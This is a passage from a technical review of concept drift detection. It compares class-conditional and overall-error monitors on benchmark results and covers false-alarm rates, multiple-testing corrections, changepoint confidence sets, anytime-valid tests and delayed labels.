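CDM had the shortest delay for 13 of the 15 combinations of species. Scan-B was slightly faster for the other two (all four species, and species 2, 3 and 4).

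If CDM is faster because it separates the changed class from the unchanged ones, its lead should shrink as more classes change. Its lead over Scan-B does shrink, from 14% to nothing, but CDM was about 28% faster than QT-EWMA when one species changed and 29% faster when all four did. Stucchi and colleagues point out that CDM's lead over QT-EWMA is larger for one species than for four, which is true in number of items (72 compared with 37) but not as a proportion of the delay.

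Part of CDM's lead over QT-EWMA may come from the settings. Both used a λ of 0.03, at which a moving average covers the equivalent of about 66 items. That is about one item for each of QT-EWMA's 64 bins. CDM had 16 bins for each species, or about four items per bin, and updated them only when that species appeared, so its averages covered a longer stretch of the stream. A smaller λ might have helped QT-EWMA detect changes faster.

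CDM's lead over Scan-B is also smaller than we might expect, since Scan-B needed only 16% more items. With four equally common classes, a detector that follows the overall mean needs at least four times as many items as one that follows the mean of the changed class. One reason for the smaller gap is that Scan-B compares whole distributions, and mixing the classes weakens a change in the distribution less than a change in the mean.

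The high rate of false alarms is probably another reason the differences between detectors look small. Any alarm after the change counts as a detection, even if it is a coincidence. A detector that raised alarms at random, once every 375 items on average, would have an average delay of about 375 items. No detector could do much worse unless the drift made its alarms rarer.

Few operators would accept a false alarm every 375 items, but the experiment does not show what happens at stricter thresholds. CDM's lead over Scan-B might grow there, because Scan-B's test block would still contain only about 12 items of any one species.

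Detection speed depended as much on which species changed as on how many did. CDM detected a change in species 2 alone after 125 items, but needed an average of 131 when species 1, 3 and 4 changed together. Temperature probably affected the recordings of species 2 the most.

Stucchi and colleagues also ranked the four detectors on each of the 450 changes. CDM had the best average rank at 1.70, followed by Scan-B at 2.36, ECDD at 2.42 and QT-EWMA at 3.52. CDM's lead over ECDD and QT-EWMA was statistically significant, but its lead over Scan-B was significant in only one of two tests.

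The conditions favoured CDM, because the classes were balanced and every label arrived immediately. When one species changed, CDM detected it only 29 items sooner than Scan-B on average. If the labels had arrived more than 29 items late, Scan-B would usually have detected the change first. But the test had only four classes, all balanced, so it did not cover a change in a rare class among many others, where labels should help most.

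### Drift in one class out of many

Korycki and Krawczyk tested RBM-IM, which monitors the reconstruction error of each class, on streams with up to 20 classes of very different sizes. They compared it with five result monitors: WSTD, RDDM and FHDDM, which monitor overall error, and PerfSim and DDM-OCI, which are designed for classes of unequal size.

The experiments used 12 artificial streams with 5, 10 or 20 classes. Each stream had one version in which only the smallest class drifted, another in which the two smallest did, and so on up to all the classes. Each class's share of the data also changed during the stream, and common classes could become rare.

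The paper reports the following results:

- The three monitors of overall error did clearly worse when fewer than 80% of the classes drifted. Below 50%, they ignored the drift completely.
- PerfSim and DDM-OCI did well when more than 90% of the classes drifted. They got worse below 70% and were at their worst below 30%.
- RBM-IM did well even when only one class drifted.

These results suggest a much larger advantage for class-conditional monitoring than the insect experiment does. However, the researchers attached each detector to a classifier that relied on the detector's alarms to adapt, and measured the classifier's multi-class AUC rather than detection delay or false alarms. A detector that raised constant false alarms could score well if frequent updates happened to help the classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues call this proxy evaluation. They object that it mixes the detector's quality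 with the model's ability to adapt, and does not show whether or when the detector found the drift.

The direction of the result is also surprising. If a detector misses the drift and the classifier never adapts, the classifier should do better when fewer classes drift, because more of what it learned is still correct. In a stream with 20 classes, each class appears in 10% of the class pairs. If one class drifted and the classifier's scores for its pairs fell from perfect to random, the average AUC would drop by only five percentage points. A larger drop would need another cause, such as a failure to adapt to the changes in class shares. The test therefore can't separate a detector's response to few-class drift from its response to the other changes.

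Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. In a separate experiment on 24 streams, the classifier used with WSTD had an AUC of 19.8% on an artificial stream with 20 classes and 9.5% on sensor data with 57 classes. Random scores normally give an AUC of 50%, but the paper describes results like these as slightly better than random guessing.

Tied scores are one possible explanation for the low figures. Under Wang and Minku's definition, which the RBM-IM paper cites, a member of the right class must score strictly higher than a member of the other class. A classifier that gave every item the same probability of belonging to a class would score 0% for that class, so the low figures may mean that the classifier ignored the rare classes.

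In the same experiment, RBM-IM's lead over DDM-OCI on the artificial streams grew with the number of classes, averaging 1.8 percentage points with 5 classes, 7.2 with 10 and 13.3 with 20. The streams with more classes also had more unequal class sizes, so either factor could be the cause. When the researchers varied the inequality separately, PerfSim and DDM-OCI stayed stable until the largest class was about 200 times as common as the smallest, while RBM-IM stayed stable up to 500 times.

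Another problem with the DDM-OCI comparison is that Korycki and Krawczyk describe the method as monitoring recall for every class. The original method, by Wang and colleagues, handles only two classes and monitors recall only for the smaller one. Wang and Minku, whom Korycki and Krawczyk cite as the source for DDM-OCI, say that earlier methods for classes of unequal size were all limited to two classes.

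Korycki and Krawczyk must therefore have used an extended version of DDM-OCI, which they do not describe. They list drift thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95, while the original method signals drift when recall falls by about three standard errors. Their results may be weak evidence of how the original DDM-OCI performs, or how a well-designed monitor of every class's recall would perform. Such a monitor would test each class separately, so its ability to detect a fall in one class's recall would not depend on how many other classes had drifted.

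RBM-IM may still be better than the older detectors at finding drift in one class. Showing this would require reporting how often and how quickly each detector raised an alarm for the class that had changed.

### How monitors of overall error cope with local drift

The benchmark by Aguiar and Cano measures detection directly. It contains 2,760 artificial streams of 100,000 items each, with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. All but 24 contain one drift, which changes one or several classes, either in part (local drift) or as a whole (global drift).

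The study describes nine detectors, although its tables list eleven. All of them monitor the overall error of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one item at a time. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 5,000 items after the drift.

The paper rates ADWIN and the Page–Hinkley test best overall. ADWIN compares the average error in older and newer parts of a window. In the table, recall is the percentage of drifts the detector found in time, and precision is the percentage of its alarms that were correct.

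| Kind of drift | ADWIN recall | ADWIN precision | ADWIN delay | Page–Hinkley recall | Page–Hinkley precision | Page–Hinkley delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, in part | 22% | 5.5% | 2,728 | 64% | 5.2% | 2,176 |
| One class, as a whole | 39% | 8.2% | 1,909 | 76% | 5.9% | 1,737 |
| Several classes, in part | 30% | 7.2% | 2,360 | 71% | 5.2% | 1,956 |
| Several classes, as a whole | 43% | 8.0% | 2,033 | 76% | 4.9% | 1,706 |

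Both detectors performed worst when only part of one class changed. They did better when one whole class changed than when parts of several classes did, so in these experiments the extent of the change within a class mattered more than the number of classes affected.

Some of these detections were probably luck. On the 24 streams without drift, ADWIN raised an average of 3.8 false alarms per stream and Page–Hinkley raised 12.5. If false alarms come at random times, the chance of at least one in any 5,000 items is about 17% for ADWIN and 46% for Page–Hinkley. ADWIN's 22% recall for the hardest kind of drift is therefore only slightly better than chance. Page–Hinkley's 64% exceeds chance by more, but chance could still account for much of it.

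The other detectors show the same trade-off between missed drifts and false alarms. EDDM detected 97% of the partial changes in one class, but it raised about 63,000 alarms per stream when nothing had changed. DDM raised 2.7 false alarms per stream but detected only 5% of those changes.

The detectors found global drift more often than local drift for only some kinds of change. When a new class appeared, ADWIN detected it in 52% to 58% of streams, and Page–Hinkley in 85% to 94%. When the clusters of a single class moved, ADWIN detected 21% of the changes, whether some or all of the clusters moved. Page–Hinkley detected 58% when some moved and 54% when all did. The results were similar for clusters that merged or split.

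The classifier may explain this. Aguiar and Cano found that the Hoeffding tree adapted well when clusters moved, merged or split, and these changes were often gradual. If the tree learns the new positions quickly, its errors barely rise and the detector has little to respond to.

The benchmark shows that monitors of overall error are poor at detecting local drift in one class. It includes no detector that monitors classes separately, so it does not show whether that would work better. It also includes no input monitor. Aguiar and Cano recommend that future research look for drift within individual classes.

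### Changing one class in real data

In their 2026 framework, Cerqueira and colleagues inject drift into real data, so the data are realistic and the time of the drift is known. They first shuffle the data to remove any drift that is already there. From a random point onwards, they then change every item in a fixed way. Two of their four changes affect a chosen class:

- In a label swap, every item of the chosen class gets the label of another class, but its features stay the same.
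- In a class prior change, the framework randomly drops items of the chosen class, which makes that class rarer.

The other two changes don't target a class. One shuffles every item's features into the same random order, and the other drops all items whose value for a chosen feature is above the median.

The researchers tested 14 detectors on seven data sets with 2 to 10 classes and repeated each test 50 times. They tuned each detector on six data sets and tested it on the seventh, because tuning and testing on the same data can make a detector look better than it is. An alarm counted only if it came within 500 to 2,500 items after the end of the drift, depending on the data set. The classifier was again a Hoeffding tree that kept learning, and labels arrived immediately.

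The table gives results for sudden drift. F1 combines recall and precision in one score, which is 1 if the detector finds every drift and raises no false alarms.

| Detector | Label swap: recall | Label swap: F1 | One class rarer: recall | One class rarer: F1 | Features rearranged: recall | Features rearranged: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED (errors) | 58% | 0.37 | 36% | 0.30 | 93% | 0.61 |
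| STEPD (errors) | 58% | 0.33 | 39% | 0.28 | 92% | 0.53 |
| ADWIN (errors) | 47% | 0.16 | 51% | 0.31 | 55% | 0.27 |
| ABCD (errors) | 37% | 0.25 | 17% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.51 |
| STUDD (imitation of the classifier) | 41% | 0.11 | 38% | 0.10 | 75% | 0.27 |
| ABCD(X) (inputs) | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.98 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, did best on label swaps but still missed about four in ten of them. They found more than nine in ten of the drifts that rearranged the features of every class.

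The input monitor, ABCD(X), had the best results when the features changed but detected nothing when only one class changed. It could not have detected label swaps, because they change only the labels.

Cerqueira and colleagues give the same explanation for the class that became rarer, but it does not fit that case, because dropping items of one class changes p(x) unless their inputs have the same distribution as those of the other classes combined. A different input monitor could therefore have detected the change. ABCD(X) probably missed it because it monitors how well the inputs can be reconstructed from a compressed version, and making a class rarer may hardly affect this. A separate test of class shares would detect the change directly.

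STUDD does not use true labels either, but it appears to detect 41% of label swaps. Its low F1 means most of its alarms were false, so many of these detections may have been coincidences. The classifier also learned from the swapped labels, which would change its predictions and could make STUDD imitate them less accurately.

A class-conditional monitor such as CDM should detect a label swap, because the class that receives the new items would contain inputs unlike its earlier ones, and the class that lost them would stop appearing. The framework is the closest recent benchmark to few-class drift, but none of its 14 detectors monitors each class separately, and none of its four changes alters the features of only one class.

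The scores of result monitors also depend on the classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the label-swap test on one data set with five classifiers and concluded that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. There were large exceptions, however. Page–Hinkley's F1 was between 0 and 0.06 with four of the classifiers and 0.78 with the fifth, a boosted ensemble.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) makes a related criticism of drift benchmarks, arguing that detectors measure drift only through statistics from a classifier and that researchers should test a detector without a learning classifier before testing it with one. The first claim is true of result monitors, but class-conditional monitors and many input monitors need no classifier. Comparing them with result monitors on a single classifier could therefore misrepresent their relative speed.

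### Does a harmless change deserve an alarm?

ECDD can only detect changes that increase the classifier's errors. In the insect experiment, many of the temperature changes barely affected the error rate, and some reduced it. ECDD was slow to detect changes in the insects' flight, but some of its long delays were not failures for an operator who only cares about misclassified insects.

Stucchi and colleagues examined this difference with their simulation of two round clouds of points. They moved only the second cloud, placing its centre at many positions on a grid, and ran 5,000 tests at each position. CDM's delay depended on how far the cloud moved, not on the direction. ECDD detected the change quickly when the cloud moved towards the other class, but very slowly when it moved away from that class or at right angles to the line between the two centres.

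CDM detected change faster than ECDD, often by a lot, except in a small triangular area where a short move caused a large rise in errors. Even there, ECDD's lead was substantial only very close to the starting point, where the change was tiny and both detectors did badly.

ECDD's advantage in that small area probably comes from testing only one quantity. CDM tests for any change in 16 bins, so it needs stronger evidence to distinguish a small change from noise.

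To judge whether a faster alarm helps when errors have not risen, we can check how much retraining would improve the classifier. Suppose the classes are equally common, their centres start 2 apart, and the second class's points then all move by 1. Before the move, the best boundary misclassifies 15.9% of the points.

| Direction of the move | Errors with the old boundary | Errors with the best new boundary | Gain from retraining |
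|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the other class | 32.9% | 30.9% | 2.1 points |
| At right angles | 15.9% | 13.2% | 2.7 points |
| Away from the other class | 9.1% | 6.7% | 2.4 points |

Retraining helps by a similar amount in all three cases, but least in the only case where errors rise. Most of the extra errors in that case come from greater overlap between the classes, which no decision boundary can fix. A rise in errors is therefore a poor guide to whether retraining will help.

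This example favours CDM because the two classes overlap. If the centres start 6 apart, the old boundary misclassifies only 0.13% of the points. After one centre moves by 1 at right angles to the line between them, the old boundary still misclassifies 0.13%, and the best new boundary misclassifies 0.12%. CDM would raise an alarm just as quickly, but retraining would barely reduce the error.

Sethi and Kantardzic make essentially this objection to monitors that track only the inputs, and it also applies to CDM if its operators retrain the classifier after every alarm.

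Automatic retraining can greatly reduce accuracy. Aguiar and Cano compared a Hoeffding tree that simply kept learning with one that they replaced whenever ADWIN signalled drift. Replacement lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 50.1% when part of one class changed, and from 58.8% to 45.5% when several classes changed as a whole. Many of ADWIN's alarms were false, and each replacement discarded what the old tree had learned about the classes that had not changed.

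A third version of the tree monitored each branch and replaced only those where errors had risen. When part of one class changed, this version had an accuracy of 70.7%, better than the other two. Replacing the whole tree did help on eight real insect streams in which all the classes drifted, raising average accuracy from 59.5% to 62.3%, but replacing individual branches raised it to 63.6%.

These results are a reason not to replace the whole classifier after every alarm. They don't show that detecting harmless changes is a mistake, because the alarms that did the damage came from ADWIN, which monitors errors. Result monitors can also raise alarms when the correct labels for each input have not changed. *What Changed?* reports such alarms from several detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, in streams where only the mix of inputs changed.

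Hinder and colleagues distinguish the aim of keeping a model accurate from that of detecting and describing changes in the data. For the second aim, a change should not be ignored just because the error rate stays the same. Gower-Winter and Krempl add that detectors based on a classifier's results are reliable only if changes in its performance reliably indicate drift, which they often did not in the insect data.

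An alarm about a harmless change is therefore worth raising if it leads to an investigation, but it should not automatically lead to a new classifier. To decide whether to retrain, operators could train a second classifier on some of the recent labelled items and compare its errors with the old one's on the rest. This measures the benefit of retraining directly, but confirming a gain of two or three percentage points can take many labelled items.

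A detector could also help by reporting the kind of drift it finds. *What Changed?* tested such a monitor on 40 artificial streams, some with real drift, some with changes only in the inputs and some with no change. The monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drift and identified the type correctly every time. With only 40 streams, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

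## False alarms, and identifying which class changed and when

A class-conditional monitor for ten classes runs ten tests, and any of them can raise a false alarm. CDM still avoids raising ten times as many false alarms as a single test, because each labelled item goes to only one of the ten.

### Why CDM's false alarms do not multiply

The proof by Stucchi and colleagues takes only a few lines. QT-EWMA's thresholds give every class's test the same chance α of a false alarm at each item. Suppose nothing has changed and a new item arrives:

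1. The item has one label, so only that class's test can raise an alarm.
2. Whichever class it is, the chance of an alarm is α.
3. The overall chance is the average over the possible labels, weighted by class share: π₁α + π₂α + … + π_M α.
4. The shares add up to 1, so the overall chance is α.

The chance of a false alarm is α at every item, so the expected wait for one is 1/α items, regardless of the number of classes. For example, with ten equally common classes and an ARL0 of 375, each test raises a false alarm about once per 375 items of its own class. That is about once per 3,750 items of the stream, so the ten tests together raise about one false alarm per 375 items of the stream.

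In simulations on insect recordings with no change, CDM's average time to a false alarm was between 365 and 375 items, compared with a target of 375. Scan-B and ECDD were less accurate, so the researchers had to set their targets to 300 and 400, respectively, to get about the same result.

False alarms do multiply when every test receives new data at every step, as when ten sensors all report once a minute. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies this situation. If each sensor's test has an α of 1/375 and the sensors are independent, the first false alarm comes after about 38 minutes on average.

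### What the proof assumes

The chance α has to be constant, and an ARL0 of 1/α for each test is not enough. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at its first item half the time and otherwise at its 749th. Its ARL0 is 375, but ten such tests on ten equally common classes would together have an ARL0 of about 9. Stucchi and colleagues note that Scan-B and ECDD do not guarantee a constant α, so running a copy of either for each class could produce false alarms at an unplanned rate.

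Items also have to be independent. Connections from one attacker often resemble each other, and if 20 of them arrive in a row, they may all fall into the same bin and trigger an alarm even though attacks in general have not changed. The labels have to be correct too, because a normal connection labeled "attack" goes to the wrong test.

Another limitation is that α is an average over many possible sets of reference data. The simulations used new reference data for every stream, but an operator usually has only one set per class. If a class's histogram happens to fit badly, that class will keep having more false alarms than planned.

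The overall chance of a false alarm stays at α even if class shares change. If attacks rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, the sum goes from 0.8α + 0.2α to 0.6α + 0.4α, which is still α. Labels can also arrive in bursts. The published proof assumes that labels are independent, which is stricter than necessary because the chance of a false alarm is α whatever the label.

### From items to days

At 1,000 labels a day, an ARL0 of 375 means between two and three false alarms a day. Their effect on a rare class depends on the difference between class time, which counts only that class's items, and stream time, which counts all items.

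A class that makes up 1% of the labels produces one false alarm every 37,500 labels, or about one every five weeks. If a real change in this class takes 40 of its items to detect, collecting them takes 4,000 labels, or four days. In that time, the other classes produce about ten false alarms.

CDM's published algorithm stops at the first alarm, so operators must decide what to restart. If they restart every test after each alarm, the rare class's test will receive only about four items between restarts and will almost never detect a change. They should restart only the test that raised the alarm and let the others keep their moving averages.

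They can also choose a longer ARL0. One false alarm a month requires an ARL0 of 30,000 labels, but the rare class's test would then produce only one false alarm every eight years. That is much stricter than most operators need, and it would make the test slow to detect real changes.

The proof suggests a way to avoid this. If class m has its own false-alarm chance α_m, the overall chance per label is the sum of π_m α_m. Operators could let the 1% class raise a false alarm every 600 of its own items, and the other classes one every 59,400 of theirs. Each group would then raise one false alarm per 60,000 labels, keeping the overall rate at one per 30,000. But ARL0 would then depend on the class shares. If the rare class grew to 10% of the stream, ARL0 would fall to about 5,500.

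### Testing every class on the same batch

Some teams prefer to collect a week of labels and then test every class at once, so each test could raise a false alarm at the same time. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm from K tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is correct if the tests are independent. For ten classes tested at a 5% level, the chance is about 40%.

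The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each class at 5%/10, or 0.5%. Holm's correction, from 1979, gives the same protection and can detect more changes. It sorts the classes by p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if the class has not changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

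The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. With ten classes, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with 5% × k/10 and flags every class up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. The table shows how the three methods would treat the four smallest p-values.

| Class | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 0.0010 | 0.0050 (changed) | 0.0050 (changed) | 0.0050 (changed) |
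| Port scanning | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 (changed) | 0.0100 (changed) |
| Malware | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 (changed) |
| Normal traffic | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | not reached | 0.0200 |

Without a correction, the team would report all four classes. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of reporting any unchanged class to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the average fraction of reported classes that have not changed. It suits a team that can tolerate investigating a few unchanged classes.

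These corrections apply to only one batch at a time, so a team that uses Holm's method every week may still flag an unchanged class about once every 20 weeks. For a hospital that runs many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate over a continuing series of tests.

### How often is the named class the right one?

Stucchi and colleagues do not report how often CDM named the right class, but their detection delays allow an estimate. When one of the four insect species changed, CDM raised an alarm after 180 items on average, of which about 135 came from the three unchanged species. Each of those 135 items had a 1 in 375 chance of causing a false alarm. About 36% of the alarms would therefore have named the wrong species, assuming the species were equally common and the thresholds worked as intended.

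By the same calculation, about 18% of alarms would name an unchanged species when two species changed, and 7% when three did. In general, if only class j has changed, the chance of naming the wrong class is:

(1 − π_j) × average delay / ARL0

A longer ARL0 greatly reduces the chance of naming the wrong species. If an ARL0 of 10,000 doubled the delay to 360 items, that chance would be under 3%. A rare class needs an even longer ARL0. If detection takes 4,000 labels, keeping the chance of error below 5% requires an ARL0 of about 80,000.

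Even when an alarm correctly identifies a class that has changed, other classes may have changed too. Suppose password guessers and port scanners both start using a new tool on the same day, and port scans are a fifth as common as password-guessing attempts. If both changes are equally easy to detect, the alarm for port scanning will take about five times as long to go off. Operators should keep the port-scanning test running after the first alarm, and should not conclude that port scanning is unchanged until they have seen enough port scans to detect a change.

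Operators who cannot wait could test the other nine classes as a batch, with Holm's correction. This works because the inputs of one class do not affect when another class's test raises an alarm. Confirming the original alarm requires new items from its class, since the items that caused it are bound to look unusual.

### Limits on naming the right classes

Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that no monitor with a finite ARL0 can guarantee that its first alarm will usually be right. If nothing ever changes, the monitor still raises an alarm eventually, and every stream it flags is a mistake. The false discovery rate at the first alarm is then 100%, even if the alarm comes after 10,000 observations.

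They propose limiting the "error over patience" instead, which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. Their method keeps a score M for each stream. One way to update the score is:

M = (M + 1) × L

Here L is the probability of the new observation if the stream has changed, divided by its probability if the stream has not changed. While the stream is unchanged, L averages 1, so the expected score grows by only 1 per observation. After a change, the score usually grows much faster.

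Suppose operators monitor ten streams, will act within 1,000 steps and want a false discovery rate of at most 5%. The e-d-BH method finds the largest r for which the r highest scores are all at least 200,000/r, and flags those r streams. A stream flagged alone therefore needs a score of at least 200,000, while two streams flagged together need at least 100,000 each.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas assume that every stream receives an observation at each step. A lower limit should work for classes, because each item updates only one score. Their proof adds up the expected scores of the unchanged streams. With ten classes, this total grows by at most 1 per item instead of 10, so a limit of 20,000/r would give the same guarantee. The same reduction appears in CDM's proof.

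Identifying which streams changed also takes more evidence than detecting that something changed. A monitor can raise a general alarm by combining weak evidence from several streams, but it needs strong evidence from a particular stream to identify that stream as changed.

Ba reports a simulation of this difference for the categories of a single discrete variable, such as the topics of questions to a bank's chatbot, rather than for the inputs within each class. The drift was concentrated in two of the variable's five categories. The method flagged a category if it contributed more than 40% of the total change.

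| Items in each of the two samples | Exactly the right categories named |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

According to Ba, the test for any change was already decisive with 500 items, so a team that needs to know which categories changed should plan for more data.

The exact percentages are doubtful. The paper reports that the method named 2.4 categories on average at 500 items, but at most two categories can each contribute over 40% of a total. For another simulation, it reports a false discovery rate of 26% for 20 uncorrected tests, 15 of them on unchanged features, but the rate should be about 11% at a 5% significance level.

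The results also do not transfer directly to class-conditional monitoring, where the inputs of one class can change without affecting those of any other. By contrast, the share of one category can rise only if another falls, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the change.

### Estimating when the change began

An alarm always comes after the change that caused it. To investigate why the change happened, operators need to know when it began, for example to check whether it followed a new security rule. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, criticises existing monitors for treating the time of the alarm as the time of the change.

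CDM's moving averages do not record when a change began, so operators also need to store each class's recent items, or at least their bins. To find the starting point that best explains the data, they calculate the log of the ratio of each item's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. They then sum these values from each possible starting point to the alarm and choose the starting point with the highest total.

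The table applies this to the last ten attacks before an alarm in the login example, when a quarter of the attacks slow down. The share of slow attacks rises from 10% to 35%, so each slow attack adds ln 3.5, or about 1.25, to the evidence for a change. Medium and fast attacks become less common, so each one counts against a change.

| Attack | Speed | Value | Total from here to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
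| 1 | Slow | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| 2 | Medium | −0.36 | 1.88 |
| 3 | Fast | −0.41 | 2.23 |
| 4 | Medium | −0.36 | 2.64 |
| 5 | Fast | −0.41 | 3.00 |
| 6 | Slow | 1.25 | 3.40 |
| 7 | Medium | −0.36 | 2.15 |
| 8 | Slow | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 9 | Very fast | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | Slow | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The best estimate of when the change began is attack 6, but attack 1 is almost as good, so reporting a range of possible times would be more honest than reporting a single one. In practice, the operators would also have to estimate the new distribution from the items after each possible starting point, which adds uncertainty.

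*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to calculate such a range after an alarm from any detector. The method tests each item up to the alarm as a possible start of the change. It rejects an item if the data before it already look changed, or if the data after it still look unchanged. The remaining items form the confidence set.

A 95% confidence set contains the true start of the change at least 95% of the time, provided that the alarm came after the change. This condition is unavoidable for a detector with a finite ARL0, because such a detector can raise a false alarm before any change has occurred, when there is no true start for the set to contain.

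Frequent false alarms also usually make the set wider. The method needs stronger evidence to rule out an item as the start of the change if the detector would probably have raised a false alarm before reaching it. This probability is easy to calculate for CDM. With an ARL0 of 375, a class's test has a 7% chance of reaching its 1,000th item without a false alarm, so the method tests that item at a level of 5% × 7%, or about 0.35%. With an ARL0 of 10,000, the level is about 4.5%, so the set would usually be narrower.

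The basic version of the method requires the distribution before the change to be known exactly. CDM only estimates it from reference data, so an operator with few reference items should treat the resulting set as approximate.

The last step is to convert class time into stream time. If the confidence set spans 12 consecutive items of a class that makes up 1% of labels, it covers about 1,200 labels, or more than a day at 1,000 labels a day. Items from other classes can narrow this range only if those classes changed at the same moment.

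### Tests that stay valid however often operators look

A 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if operators run it once, on a sample size they chose in advance. If they rerun it after every new label, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often operators check and whenever they stop.

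Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply this idea to a classifier's error rate. Their test works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operators measure the error rate on held-out data and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. They choose how large a rise they are willing to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points.
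3. After each new label, the test calculates a lower limit for the error rate since deployment. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of limits that are all correct at the same time with high probability.
4. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit is higher than the original upper limit plus the tolerated rise.

As long as the error rate does not rise by more than the tolerated amount, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operators choose. This holds even if the data keep drifting.

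The test can also be turned into a change detector with a finite ARL0 by starting a new copy at every item and raising an alarm when any copy does. ARL0 is then at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% guarantees an ARL0 of at least 20 items, and guaranteeing 10,000 items requires a δ of 0.01%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the error rate over all classes, so their test can miss serious harm to a small class. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it would treat as harmless the earlier example, in which recall falls from 90% to 50% for a class with a 2% share. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related detector that takes longer to detect smaller rises in average loss, so it would also be slow to detect this change.

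Operators could instead run a separate test on each class's error rate. Anytime-valid monitoring has been applied to predictive risk, calibration, fairness and forecasts, according to the review in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026). The closest to a class-by-class version is in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which tests reports of harm separately for each group of people and divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups.

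An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, and these chances add up across classes. With ten classes and a total limit of 5%, each class's test would have a δ of 0.5%. CDM needs no such correction because it limits how often false alarms occur per item, and each item goes to only one test.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes an anytime-valid test of the inputs within each class. The test ranks how unusual each new item is compared with earlier items of the same class. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely. The test starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that they are not. Without a change, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Like CDM, the test remains valid when class shares change. It also allows labels that depend on each other, such as the letters in a handwritten text.

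On a well-known set of 9,298 handwritten digits, the capital reached about 10 billion, which is overwhelming evidence that the handwriting or the scanning had changed. However, Vovk's test keeps a single capital for all ten digits, so it does not show which digit changed. Keeping a separate capital for each digit would show this, but each capital would have to reach 200 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

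Another weakness is that changed items join the set the test uses for comparison. Such items gradually stop looking unusual, so a change the test misses early may become harder to detect.

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm also slows detection when a change comes late, because the test has to spread a fixed chance of false alarm over an unlimited future. One version that Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe gives a change at item j a starting weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). If the change comes at item 10,000, detecting it can take about 18 more units of evidence than with their finite-ARL0 method. In the login example, when a quarter of the attacks slow down, each labelled connection provides 0.047 units on average, so the stricter guarantee could delay the alarm by about 390 connections.

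## Labels that arrive late, rarely, selectively or wrongly

Most methods that use labels assume that every item gets a correct label right after the classifier's prediction. In practice, an analyst may need weeks to confirm an attack and may check only a small part of the traffic. Late or scarce labels delay an alarm. Checking only suspicious items or mislabeling items is worse, because either can hide a change completely or make an unchanged class seem to have changed.

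### How long operators have to wait

Suppose a monitor needs d items of class j to detect a change. The expected time from the change to the alarm is:

L + d / (r · q · π_j)

The monitor receives r · q · π_j labelled members of a class per day, where r is the number of items per day, q is the fraction of them that get a label, and π_j is the class's share of items. If a network has 10,000 connections a day, analysts label 2% of them, and port scans make up 1% of traffic, the monitor receives two labelled port scans a day. Collecting 40 takes 20 days, so the alarm comes after 20 days plus L, the time a label takes to arrive.

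The formula assumes that analysts choose connections at random and that every label takes equally long. It also gives only an average; in this example, collecting 40 port scans usually takes between 17 and 23 days.

| Labelling | L | Days to collect 40 port scans | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of connections, checked the next day | 1 day | 20 | 21 days |
| 10% of connections, checked the next day | 1 day | 4 | 5 days |
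| All connections, labelled after a month | 30 days | 0.4 | 30.4 days |
| 2% of connections, labelled after a month | 30 days | 20 | 50 days |

Checking 2% of connections promptly reveals the change more than nine days sooner than labelling all of them after a month, and uses one-fiftieth of the labels.

An input monitor does not have to wait for labels. In the earlier example, where the mean of one class moves by 1, nine labelled members of the class were enough to detect the change, and at two a day they take 4.5 days to collect. If the class has a 1% share and all the classes start with the same mean, a monitor of the overall mean needs about 90,000 unlabelled connections, which take nine days to collect. The input monitor is therefore faster whenever labels take more than 4.5 days to arrive. If the classes are spread out enough to double the overall standard deviation, the input monitor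 needs 36 days, and the labelled monitor would still be faster with labels a month late.

Lafrance and colleagues varied L in their 20-step simulation of technology workers. They assumed 300 people a day and 500 people per step, so each step lasted about 1.7 days. A result monitor raised an alarm when the classifier's precision fell more than 5 percentage points below its starting value.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
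|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | step 6 |
| One week | 4 | step 10 |
| One month | 18 | none by step 20 |
| One year | 219 | none by step 20 |

In the last two rows, the simulation ended before the monitor's first alarm was due. With labels a month late, that alarm was due at step 24. With labels a year late, it was due at step 225, about 375 days after the drift began and 11 months after it was complete. The researchers consider a year's delay the most realistic for this kind of outcome.

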